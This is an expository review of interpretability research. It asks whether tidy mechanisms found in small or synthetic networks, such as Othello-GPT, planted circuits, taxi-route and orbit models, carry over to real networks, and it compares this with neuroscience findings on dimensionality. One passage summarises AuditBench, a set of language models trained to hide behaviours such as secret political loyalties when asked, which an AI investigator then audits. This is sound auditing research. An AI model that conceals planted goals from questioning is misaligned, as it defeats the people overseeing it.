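The obvious objection to planted mechanisms is that they are tidy themselves. A person or a language model wrote each program, and a typical network in the collection runs only one. A method could find every such circuit and still fail on a disorderly network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) raises the wider concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar", which describes Gupta and colleagues' benchmark better than their own term, "worst-case analysis". Gupta and colleagues reason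 that a method that fails on their benchmark won't work on the largest language models, but small networks with one clean circuit each are closer to a best case.

Some researchers have tried to plant less orderly mechanisms. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso trained networks in which several circuits run through the same feed-forward block. They hoped that individual neurons would serve unrelated purposes, as they often do in language models, but didn't get the chance to check. They also suspected that swapping only one idle part at a time during training left another loophole, because two idle parts could compensate for each other, so they swapped random groups instead.

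Most circuit-finding methods corrupt connections and keep those whose corruption changes the output. If two separate paths carry the same information and either is enough, corrupting the first leaves the output unchanged because the second still works. A method that discards connections as it goes will drop the first path, keep the second because the output now depends on it, and report only one. A method that estimates each connection's effect with everything else intact will get roughly zero for both and report neither. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, checked these predictions by building this redundancy into a one-layer transformer.

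The reverse procedure, which starts from a corrupted run and restores connections, finds both paths. However, it can miss connections when a mechanism needs two inputs at once, so Chen and colleagues combine the two procedures. Their result shows that a standard method can make a network look too tidy by finding only one path where there are two. That path will reproduce the behaviour well enough to pass the usual check.

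*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activity with deliberately messy statistics. It generates this activity from 16,384 features packed into 768 dimensions. Some features are common and others rare, some tend to occur together, and about two-thirds belong to hierarchies, much as "golden retriever" applies only where "dog" does. None of the types of sparse autoencoder tested recovered the features perfectly. One type reproduced the activity well but learned the features badly, which a researcher without the true features could have mistaken for success. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial features to check whether common scores for sparse autoencoders track their real quality. Other studies have tested sparse autoencoders on formal languages, whose grammar researchers can write down. Every feature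 in *SynthSAEBench* is a direction, as sparse autoencoders assume, but some features of real language models may not be.

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a full language model and let training determine the mechanism. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that they don't disclose when asked. An AI investigator did best with tools that only let it question the model, though tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped. Its success also depended heavily on how the developers had trained the model to have the behaviour.

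These models are more realistic, but the correct answer is less certain. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them, and only 7 showed the planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than a control model. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps uncover planted behaviours will also help uncover those that arise naturally.

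This trade-off is hard to escape. Researchers can't be sure that a network trained in the ordinary way learned the mechanism they expected, but if they force a mechanism on it, they can't be sure it resembles ordinary networks. A higher score on such a benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of progress than higher accuracy at recognising images, and researchers who tune their methods to the score may end up with methods that suit planted circuits.

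### What a single small network can show

Defenders can also argue that one example is enough to show that something is possible, whether or not small networks are typical. Before Othello-GPT, a sceptic could argue that a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence would never learn more than surface patterns. A single network with an internal model of the board refutes this, even though Li and colleagues chose a game with simple rules. A selection effect can still invalidate the broader claim that networks usually form such models.

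A toy model can help explain superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This would explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things. For example, a network could store five features in a plane, with their directions 72 degrees apart, and read each feature by measuring how far the activity points in its direction. If one feature is active, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81, so a cut-off at 0.5 gives the right answer. But if the features on either side of a third are both active, each of them reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. Overlapping storage therefore works well only if features rarely occur together.

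Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using small networks and data with known features. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), this simple setting let researchers probe and refine the hypothesis. Lindner and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in their compiled x-counting network. When they compressed it to 8 dimensions, the variables it needed for the answer mostly kept their own dimensions, and the symbols it didn't need disappeared. The position markers, only one of which is active at a time, overlapped.

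The toy model's designers set it up to encourage superposition and assumed that features are directions. Its results show what a network can do under those conditions. Researchers have to study a particular language model to find out how much superposition it contains and whether its features are directions.

Researchers can also use small networks to isolate a cause, because they can change one thing at a time. For instance, they can train networks on variants of Othello with conflicting rules and see what difference it makes. This is rarely possible with a large language model, whose training data vary in thousands of ways at once. But similar limits apply here, because a factor that decides the outcome in a small network may have only a minor influence in a large one.

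## What neuroscience found about simple tasks and simple brain activity

Well before anyone trained Othello-GPT, neuroscientists asked whether simple tasks make brain activity look simple. For decades they had recorded from animals that looked at bars of light or reached for a target, and they had found orderly activity. In the 2000s, some began to ask how much of that order came from the simple stimuli and tasks.

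### The unexplained 85%

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes and one of the best-studied areas of the brain. On the standard account, each V1 neuron responds to a pattern, such as an edge at a particular angle, in one small patch of the visual field. The neuron adds up the light in its patch with positive and negative weights, and a few simple corrections turn the sum into a firing rate. In 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that about 85% of what V1 does remained unexplained.

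*What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* bases its figure on estimates of how many V1 neurons researchers had properly studied and how much of those neurons' activity the standard account could predict. Olshausen estimates that researchers had missed 5 to 10% of the neurons because their electrical pulses were too small to pick up, 5 to 10% because they didn't respond to the test images, and 50 to 60% because they fired too rarely. These groups overlap, so he estimates that researchers had adequately sampled 40% of the neurons, which he calls generous.

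Quiet neurons are easy to miss because a researcher with an electrode finds a neuron by its pulses. Suppose firing rates in V1 follow an exponential distribution with an average of one pulse per second. A researcher who notices only the neurons that fire faster than average will miss 63% of all neurons. The rest will average two pulses per second, so V1 will look twice as active as it is.

Models explained 30 to 40% of the variation in the responses of the V1 neurons that researchers had studied. In *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, Olshausen multiplies this by the 40% of neurons sampled, which gives 12 to 16% explained and leaves about 85% unexplained.

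This figure is rough because it counts the missed neurons as wholly unexplained, though some may behave like the others, and because part of the unexplained variation may be noise that no model could predict. The reasons Olshausen and Field gave for the gap matter more here than its size.

Biased stimuli were another reason, along with biased sampling. Researchers mostly showed animals bars, spots and gratings (striped patterns). They could not have tried every possible image, since even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. But testing a neuron only with bars can only show how well it detects bars. Olshausen asks whether the textbook division of V1 neurons into "simple" and "complex" cells is real or a result of testing them with bars.

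He also thinks the theories were biased, because pressure to tell a good story encourages researchers to show where a theory works and not where it fails. Räuker and colleagues made much the same complaint about interpretability in 2022.

Experiments that show a single bar on a blank screen also miss the effects of context. Knierim and Van Essen found in 1992 that V1 neurons responded 34% less on average when there was a textured background outside the patch of the visual field each neuron responds to.

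Later surveys, in which researchers recorded many neurons without hand-picking them, support the point about sampling. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron et al., 2021) describes a study in which only about 18% of mouse V1 neurons responded to gratings. Another team used a larger set of images and, for up to 70% of V1 neurons, could map the patch of the image that the neuron responded to. The teams counted different things, so the larger set of images may not explain the whole difference. In a third survey, many of the roughly 60,000 neurons didn't respond to images at all. Saskia de Vries, one of the survey's leaders, says in Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought* that the cells described in earlier studies are "a very small fraction of all neurons in the cortex".

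Simple stimuli don't always make activity look tidier. Some researchers suspected that V1 activity seemed sparse, with few neurons strongly active at once, only because experiments used gratings and bars. But *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* recounts that Vinje and Gallant found even sparser activity under natural viewing conditions. The same review notes that more recent studies of mice and monkeys have found V1 responses to be neither sparse nor simple.

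### A ceiling on dimensionality

Olshausen and Field gave reasons to expect bias but no way to calculate it. A group at Stanford later proved a theorem for one kind of simplicity, low dimensionality.

If researchers record 100 neurons, the activity at any moment is a list of 100 numbers, or a point in a space with 100 dimensions. As the animal moves, the point traces a path. If many neurons rise and fall together, the path stays close to a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 20 experiments on macaques, rodents and insects and found this pattern in almost all of them. A handful of dimensions usually captured most of the variation, however many neurons the researchers recorded.

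To count dimensions, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activity varies most, then the direction that captures most of what is left, and so on. If the variances along these directions are μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the dimensionality D is the "participation ratio":

D = (μ₁ + μ₂ + …)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

Three directions with equal variance give D = 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give D = 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

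Gao and colleagues asked how large D could be in an experiment where two monkeys, H and G, reached from a central point to one of eight targets. The reaches took 600 milliseconds on average. In monkey H, brain activity took about 126 milliseconds to change appreciably, so one reach has room for only 600/126, or about 4.8, distinct stretches of activity. Reaches in similar directions also produce similar activity. For monkey H, two directions had to differ by about 1.82 radians (104 degrees) before the activity differed much, so a full circle of 2π radians has room for about 3.5 such steps.

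The neuronal task complexity, or NTC, combines these numbers. For a task with K parameters, such as time and direction, it is

NTC = C · (L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K) / (λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λ_K)

Here each L is the range of a parameter, each λ is the distance over which activity stays correlated, and C is a constant, equal to 2/π when there are two parameters. The top of the fraction is the volume of the task's parameter space, and the bottom is the volume of a region within which activity hardly changes. For monkey H this gives 2/π × 4.8 × 3.5, or about 10.5. The theorem is that the dimensionality of the trial-averaged activity can't exceed either the NTC or the number of recorded neurons, M:

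D ≤ min(M, NTC)

| | Neurons recorded | NTC | Measured dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey H | 109 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Monkey G | 42 | 8.6 | 4.6 |

Given the theorem, finding about 7 dimensions in 109 neurons is less of a discovery about the motor cortex than it appears. If the other neurons vary as smoothly as the recorded ones, recording all 500 million or so in a macaque's motor cortex could not raise that number above 10.5. Gao and colleagues checked a version of this by discarding neurons from their data. The dimensionality of individual stretches of activity stayed about the same even after they removed two-thirds of monkey H's neurons.

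The ceiling also helps researchers diagnose why activity is low-dimensional. If D is close to the number of neurons, they should record more neurons. If it is close to the NTC, they need a harder task. They can conclude that the circuit itself keeps the activity simple only if D is far below both. Gao and colleagues think the monkeys' activity is about as complex as the task and the activity's smoothness allow. This seems slightly overstated for monkey G, whose activity reached just over half of its ceiling.

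They also proved that a random smooth surface with no other structure reaches the ceiling. Activity with no particular organisation would therefore also look low-dimensional in an experiment like this one. This supports the critics' suspicion, because low dimensionality alone is not evidence of a tidy mechanism.

Pitkow and Angelaki (2017) draw on an earlier statement of the theory to argue more broadly, in *How the Brain Might Work*, that the low-dimensional signals seen in the brain "may be an artifact of overly simple tasks". They add that an animal could solve many standard laboratory tasks with a weighted sum of its sensory signals. If natural tasks were like that, an animal could connect its sensors directly to its muscles and would not need a brain. Such tasks also make it hard to tell the stages of processing apart, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single one.

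Their "may" is appropriate, because the NTC is only an upper limit on the activity's dimensionality. Gao and colleagues built a model circuit whose activity stays well below its NTC because the wiring amplifies a few patterns and suppresses the rest.

### The assumptions behind the ceiling

The NTC depends on the brain as well as the task. If monkey H's activity had changed appreciably every 10 milliseconds instead of every 126, the ceiling for the same reaches would have been about 132 dimensions, more than the number of neurons recorded. The reaching task therefore limits dimensionality only when neural activity is also slow and smooth. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Surya Ganguli, the theorist who led the work, likewise attributes dimensionality to both the task's complexity and the way the brain encodes the task.

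Smoothness also helps researchers use the ceiling to plan experiments, because they can take correlation lengths from earlier ones. Gao and colleagues estimated that reaching to any point on a sphere, instead of around a circle, would raise the NTC to about 25. That is more than twice the ceiling for monkey H, but still far below the number of neurons in the motor cortex.

The theorem also applies only to activity averaged over trials. Monkey H made about 145 reaches in each direction, and Gao and colleagues averaged the recordings for each direction before counting dimensions. Averaging removes noise, but it also removes anything else that varies between reaches, such as attention or small movements unrelated to the task.

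These other signals can be large. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, note that brain activity without sensory input can match or exceed the activity that sensory input causes. Urai and colleagues describe experiments in which fidgeting affected neurons across the brain, even in animals performing a familiar task. Manley, Demas and colleagues, in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, found that dimensionality kept rising as they included more neurons. These findings show that an average over repeated reaches could hide a lot of activity. They are consistent with the theorem, which places no limit on activity that varies between trials.

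### Richer images

If simple stimuli keep activity simple, richer stimuli should make it more complex. Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues tested this in 2019 by showing awake mice 2,800 natural images while recording about 10,000 V1 neurons at once under a microscope. They showed each image twice, found the main directions of variation in the responses, and counted only the variance that recurred in both showings. Random fluctuations differ between showings, so the recurring variance must have come from the images.

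They found that the variance along the nth dimension was roughly proportional to 1/n, so it fell gradually, with no sharp drop after a small set of dimensions. The 100th dimension still had about a hundredth of the variance of the first. If this pattern held exactly over 2,800 dimensions, the first 40 would account for half of the variance, but it would take about 510 to reach 80%. Natural images have a similar statistical pattern, which could have caused the result. But when the researchers processed the images to remove that pattern, the 1/n pattern in the brain remained.

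They also proved that the variance can't decline much more slowly than this if the code is to be smooth. With a slower decline, tiny changes to an image could dominate the response. The limit depends on the images. If they vary in d independent ways, the variance must fall faster than 1/n raised to the power 1 + 2/d. For natural images d is very large, so the limit is close to the 1/n pattern they observed. For gratings that differ only in angle, d is 1 and the variance must fall faster than 1/n³. Applying the participation ratio to exact power laws over 2,800 dimensions shows what a difference this makes:

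| Independent ways in which the images vary | Power of 1/n at the limit | Dimensionality at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Very many | 1 | 44 |

The same smooth population could thus look almost one-dimensional with gratings and high-dimensional with photographs. As the theory predicts, the variance fell faster when the researchers showed the mice image sets with fewer dimensions. This experiment gives better evidence than the reaching study that the stimuli have an effect, because the researchers changed the images and saw the activity change with them.

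However, the result only partly supports the critics. When an experiment uses a limited number of separate stimuli, the NTC equals that number, so the dimensionality here could be at most 2,800. It was around 44, far below that limit, which points to a constraint in the brain itself. The richer images showed that the activity was much more complex than experiments with gratings could have shown, but they also revealed a new regularity, since a single formula describes how the variance declines over hundreds of dimensions.

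Other species show similar patterns. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a decline close to 1/n in macaques, though from only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a power law in people that extends from the first dimension into the thousands.

Researchers still disagree about why the pattern arises. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, prove that a population can represent images well even when its code isn't smooth. They instead explain the pattern as a trade-off between saving energy and carrying information. The pattern is also hard to measure accurately when a recording has more neurons than trials. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* develops new statistical tools for this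 problem.

Perich (2026) writes in *Dimensionality* that neuroscientists should probably now expect low-dimensional brain activity from constrained laboratory tasks. But he warns against using dimensionality to measure how complex a computation is. His example is grid cells, neurons that help rats keep track of where they are. Their activity occupies about six dimensions, but within them it lies on the surface of a doughnut, where two numbers specify any point. He compares this to a flat sheet of paper folded into an origami crane.

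Similarly, the modular addition network's five circles take up ten dimensions, two each, which is more than Gao and colleagues measured in either monkey. Yet every point on the circles depends on a single number, and the mechanism is one of the tidiest researchers have found. Low dimensionality is therefore at most evidence that a representation is simple in shape, and it is little evidence about whether the representation is unified or coherent.

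### From brains to artificial networks

The ceiling on dimensionality for separate stimuli also applies to language models, because it holds for any set of vectors. If researchers average a model's activity for each of the twelve months, those averages can span at most 12 dimensions, however large the model or complicated its activity. A low dimensionality measured from so few inputs is therefore not evidence that the model's activity is simple.

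But the ceiling a task sets on dimensionality can't explain the tidiest results from small networks. The 113 numbers in the modular addition task could spread over as many as 113 dimensions, but the circles the network arranges them in use only about ten. A shortage of inputs didn't force Othello-GPT's simple code for "mine" and "yours" either, because Othello has far more positions than the model has dimensions. By the reasoning Gao and colleagues apply to brains, the simplicity in both cases must come from the networks themselves.

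The rest of the NTC is harder to transfer. A language model processes separate tokens, and changing one word can change its activity abruptly, so there is often no natural distance over which the activity stays correlated. The calculation makes more sense for inputs that vary continuously, such as the angle of an object in a picture. Averaging over trials is usually unnecessary because a network with fixed weights produces the same activity for the same input. But researchers often average over different prompts, which removes the variation between them.

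The first of Olshausen and Field's three biases largely disappears in artificial networks, because researchers can record every unit, including the quiet ones. The biases in stimuli and theories remain. *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) pointed out that researchers could run almost any experiment on an artificial network but still lacked a meaningful understanding of how these networks work. Jonas and Kording's chip later illustrated the same problem.

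The most important difference between a monkey's brain and Othello-GPT is what each learned before anyone studied it. A monkey's brain does far more than reach for eight targets, so the reaching task shows only a small part of what it does, and a richer task can reveal more. The same is true of a language model that researchers test on a few simple prompts. Othello-GPT, by contrast, learned only Othello. If its representations are tidy, that can't be because researchers tested only a small part of what it does, but training on the game may still have made them tidy. To find out, researchers have to change the training data.

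## Whether coherent world models depend on artificial training data

The most direct way to vary a network's training data is to change the sequences while keeping the rules of the task. Random and championship Othello games follow the same rules, but random games reach a wide range of positions, while strong players keep returning to a small share of them. Ordinary text is more like the championship games, because people don't write by choosing permissible words at random. If coherent world models form only from random data, Othello-GPT is a poor guide to networks trained on human records.

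Probes alone can't show whether coherent world models depend on artificial training data. In the hypothetical lift example, a probe identified the lift's floor without error even though the network's world model was incoherent.

### Two tests of coherence

Vafa and colleagues designed tests that use only a network's predictions. They treat the world as a finite set of states, with rules that determine which moves are possible in each state and where each move leads. Lifts, board games and street maps fit this description.

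Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The lift network fails this test because, on floor 3, it allows another "up" after some lists of movements but not others.

Their distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network distinguishes them. This can require looking several moves ahead. For example, floors 1 and 2 of the lift both allow "up" and "down" as the next move, but only floor 1 allows "up, up".

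Earlier studies often checked only whether a network's top prediction was a legal next move. Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect-4 to show that a model can pass this test almost every time without any information about the board. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. If the board has 1,000 rows, each column has 1,001 possible heights and only one of them is full, so all seven columns have room in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of states. A model that always gives every column a probability of one in seven will therefore almost always predict a legal move.

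To score a network, suppose that histories s₁ and s₂ lead to states q₁ and q₂. Let B be the set of minimal sequences that the rules allow from q₁ but not from q₂. A sequence is minimal if both states allow everything up to its last move. Let Bₙ be the corresponding set for the network, which "allows" a sequence if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. Then

distinction recall = the share of B that the network allows after s₁ but not after s₂

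distinction precision = the share of Bₙ that the rules allow from q₁ but not from q₂

In the compression test, q₁ and q₂ are the same state, so B is empty and anything in Bₙ is an error. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations and give a pair of histories a score of 1 if they find no errors and 0 otherwise. This is a strict standard. If each continuation has 40 moves and the network makes random errors on one move in 1,000, it will complete all 1,200 moves without an error only 30% of the time.

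### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues ran the tests on networks that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contains an origin and a destination, followed by the compass direction of every step between them. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

They made three sets of routes. One contains the shortest path for each trip. The "noisy" set also contains shortest paths, but on 50 versions of the map in which random delays imitate traffic. The third contains random walks, which take an arbitrary street at each intersection.

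All three networks seemed to know the city. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were possible turns, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. Linear probes could usually read the current intersection from the last layer, though they managed only 10% on an untrained network. The coherence tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Sequences | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
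|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly, but for half of the states, its predictions differed between two histories that led to the same state. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, its compression score, which measures this consistency, was 1.00, so the inconsistency appeared only further along the route.

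The scores depend on the 1% threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk network's compression rises to 0.99, but its distinction recall falls to 0.11 because many impossible turns also pass the threshold. No threshold tested gave any network good scores on every measure. The random-walk network had the best compression score at every threshold.

The compression test is so strict that a network with the right map could score low because of a few random slips. Vafa and colleagues checked for this by reconstructing a map from each network's routes. They used real streets where possible and added others only when a route required them. The random-walk network's map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. They also drew a map from correct routes corrupted at the network's own error rate. That map looked much more like Manhattan,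 so random slips don't explain the network's map.

The networks also differed in how well they coped with detours. At each step, with a set probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's chosen turn with a random possible one and let it carry on. The table gives the share of routes that stayed valid and reached their destination:

| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
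|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

These results suggest that a network learns less about a city from purposeful routes than from aimless ones. However, none of the routes were recorded from actual drives. For the two shortest-path sets, the start and end points come from real taxi rides in 2014, but a program computed the paths between them. The random walks start at random intersections and don't use the taxi data. The experiment therefore compares efficient routes with random ones. Real drivers make wrong turns and run errands, so their routes might fall somewhere between the two.

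The tests also favour the random-walk network. Vafa and colleagues built the test histories from random walks, which resemble that network's training data much more than they resemble shortest paths. Detours also take the other two networks off the kind of route they were trained on. Their low scores are good evidence that they lack a map they can use anywhere in the city, but weaker evidence that they are incoherent on ordinary trips.

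### Champions and random players

Vafa and colleagues also ran the tests on the two original Othello networks, one trained on championship games and one on random synthetic games. Othello suits the compression test because players can often reach the same board by making the same moves in a different order.

| | Untrained | Championship games | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
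| Distinction precision | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games with 10% random detours | not tested | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The synthetic network scored close to perfect on all four measures. This is important evidence for defenders of known-structure tasks because it shows that at least one network has both a tidy board representation and coherent predictions. It also shows that a network can pass the compression test. But the championship network scored no better on compression than a network with random weights, even though probes could read most of its board.

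Part of this gap comes from the compression test itself, because Vafa and colleagues drew its boards from random games, which again resembled the training data of only one of the networks. The championship network's low distinction recall also may not reflect a flawed world model. Champions rarely play terrible moves, so a network that imitates them will give many legal moves a probability below 1%, and the test counts those moves as forbidden. This doesn't explain the compression score as easily, because a move is equally bad however the players reached the board.

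The bigger problem is that the synthetic training set is over a hundred times larger than the championship set, so the championship network may have had too few examples. The same problem affected the original comparison of these networks.

### Quantity or variety

The taxi sets also differ in size, but they offer some evidence that the amount of data isn't the only factor. The noisy set has ten times as many sequences as the shortest-path set, and Vafa and colleagues used it to train a network with about 17 times as many parameters, yet that network's compression score was no better than the shortest-path network's. The random-walk set is three times as large as the noisy set, but the random-walk network trained for one pass over its data and the noisy-path network for five. The noisy-path network therefore processed more tokens in total, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion. This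 suggests that the random-walk network's advantage probably came from more varied routes, although five passes over the same data are worth less than the same amount of fresh data.

Comparing random and human data fairly requires training sets of equal size. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) made such a comparison for chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, training one network on 500,000 random games and another on 500,000 high-quality games from a chess database. Each network then played various opponents, starting from ten moves taken from its own training data, until it made an illegal move or the game ended.

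The network trained on random games eventually broke the rules in 95% of games against an opponent that played random legal moves, compared with 82% for the network trained on database games. When the opponent instead played the move to which the network assigned the highest probability, the rates were 42% and 51%, respectively. At equal size, random data had no consistent advantage.

More data helped in both cases. Training on 10 million random games instead of 500,000 cut the failure rate against a random opponent from 95% to 67%. A network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess failed in 11% of games. But Balogh and Jelasity also built a hostile opponent, which looks one move ahead and picks the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. It beat the Lichess network in a little under 40% of games and the network trained on 10 million random games in 97%.

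Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this apparent success for human data was misleading, because a network that imitates people steers games toward familiar positions, where it rarely makes mistakes. To move the network away from those positions, they began the games with 60 random legal moves, 30 for each side. The Lichess network then failed in 50% of games against the random opponent and 86% against the hostile one. It had learned to play legally in the kinds of positions people reach, but did so much less reliably elsewhere.

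Even these rates are lower than those of the network trained on 10 million random games, although the comparison is rough because the openings differed. The chess results favor the idea that a network learns the rules where its data gives it enough examples over the idea that random data is always better for learning rules. However, Balogh and Jelasity measured legal moves, not compression, so their study lacks a size-matched comparison of coherence in the stricter sense.

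Balogh and Jelasity also found that the networks' moves did not always match the board that probes read from their activity. When an opponent tried to confuse the board probe, the networks trained on the largest datasets sometimes made illegal moves. For networks trained in the usual way, more than 80% of these moves were illegal even on the board that the probe read. Balogh and Jelasity then compared the change in activity that would most improve the probe's reading with the change that would most improve the predicted move. In all 24 networks they trained, the two directions were almost at right angles, as unrelated directions would be.

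They conclude that the decoded board has little causal effect on the predictions. This conclusion may be too broad, because their probes read only the last layer. A network may have already used the board to choose its move by that point. The successful interventions on Othello-GPT acted on earlier layers.

### Exact laws and nonsensical forces

If random, exhaustive data were enough to produce a coherent world model, networks trained on simulated physics should learn one, because the simulation can supply as many examples as needed and they all obey the same short law.

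Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The question was whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force F between a planet and its sun from their masses m₁ and m₂, the distance r between them and a constant G:

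F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

They tested this by training the network a little further on new tasks. They gave it the size of the force at some points in thousands of solar systems and had it predict the force at others. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. For one sample, the best fit was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not include distance. When they repeated the procedure with a simple model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law all five times.

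Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on heuristics specific to each task. Their result counts against the view that artificial data guarantees a tidy network, because few datasets are more regular than this one. But their test, unlike the compression test, measures how a network generalises after new training, and a network may represent something well enough to predict orbits without using it for a new task.

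Their Othello results show the difference. They randomly assigned boards the label 0 or 1, trained an Othello network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move orders that reach the same board. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.70, and a network with no earlier training scored 0.71. Training on Othello games had apparently not helped the network group move orders that reach the same board. Yet on the more natural task of saying which colour has more discs, the Othello network got 96% right, and the network with no earlier training got 75%. Another Othello network trained on random games had already scored 0.98 for compression.

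One reason may be that predicting legal moves doesn't always require knowing the whole board. Different boards can allow the same set of next moves, and Vafa and colleagues found that their networks were more likely to treat such boards as the same than boards with different legal moves. When they trained a network to output the full board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

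### Kepler or Newton

In a reply to the orbit study, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from how the network received its data. The original study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. A network given data in this form has to learn from examples that neighbouring bins are close together, and the original network had learned this only roughly. A linear probe could recover 86% of the variation in the coordinates from the network's code for each bin, and a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. Such imprecise positions make it hard for the network to work out the distances on which gravity depends.

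Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary continuous coordinates. With these, small errors built up until the predicted planet flew off or fell into the sun, so they also added noise to the training inputs to make the network more robust. The predictions were better than with bins, but the network still didn't represent the force precisely.

That changed when they limited how far back the network could look. Newtonian motion depends only on the present position and velocity, and two recent positions are enough to work out both. For a short time step Δt,

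next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's gravity produces an acceleration of 1 at that distance. In one time step of Δt = 0.2, it moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.02, 0.20) in the next step. With gravity, it arrives at (0.98, 0.20), which is 0.04 closer to the sun. Dividing 0.04 by Δt² gives the acceleration of 1.

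When the network was given only two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but the probes now recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. Liu and colleagues call the short-memory network Newtonian and the long-memory one Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses.

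This reply weakens the inference that a network with no Newtonian force has no tidy structure. An ellipse also describes an orbit compactly, and researchers who look only for forces will miss it, much as researchers who looked for black and white discs missed "mine" and "yours". But Liu and colleagues' long-memory network used different inputs and training, so their result doesn't show that the original network was Keplerian.

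Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier. Their sun always has the same gravity, so the force depends only on the planet's position, while the original network had to handle varying masses. The formula above gives the acceleration by adding and subtracting the previous, current and next positions. A linear probe can do the same, so finding the force in a network that predicts the next position from the last two is less surprising than it sounds. They did not edit the supposed force to see whether predictions changed, or repeat the test of generalisation to new tasks.

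The long-memory network made the more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy did not favor a Newtonian representation. Liu and colleagues obtained one by removing the information that the alternative depended on. The same artificial data and the same law can thus lead to different internal models, depending partly on details of the network's design.

### Language models

Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they would be a natural test of coherence. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements still possible after the statements given. For instance, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3 and A is two seats away from C" lead to the same state. A coherent model should accept the same further statements after either description.

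GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression score was 0.21. The best score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. All of these models are several generations old, so the figures aren't good evidence of what language models can do today.

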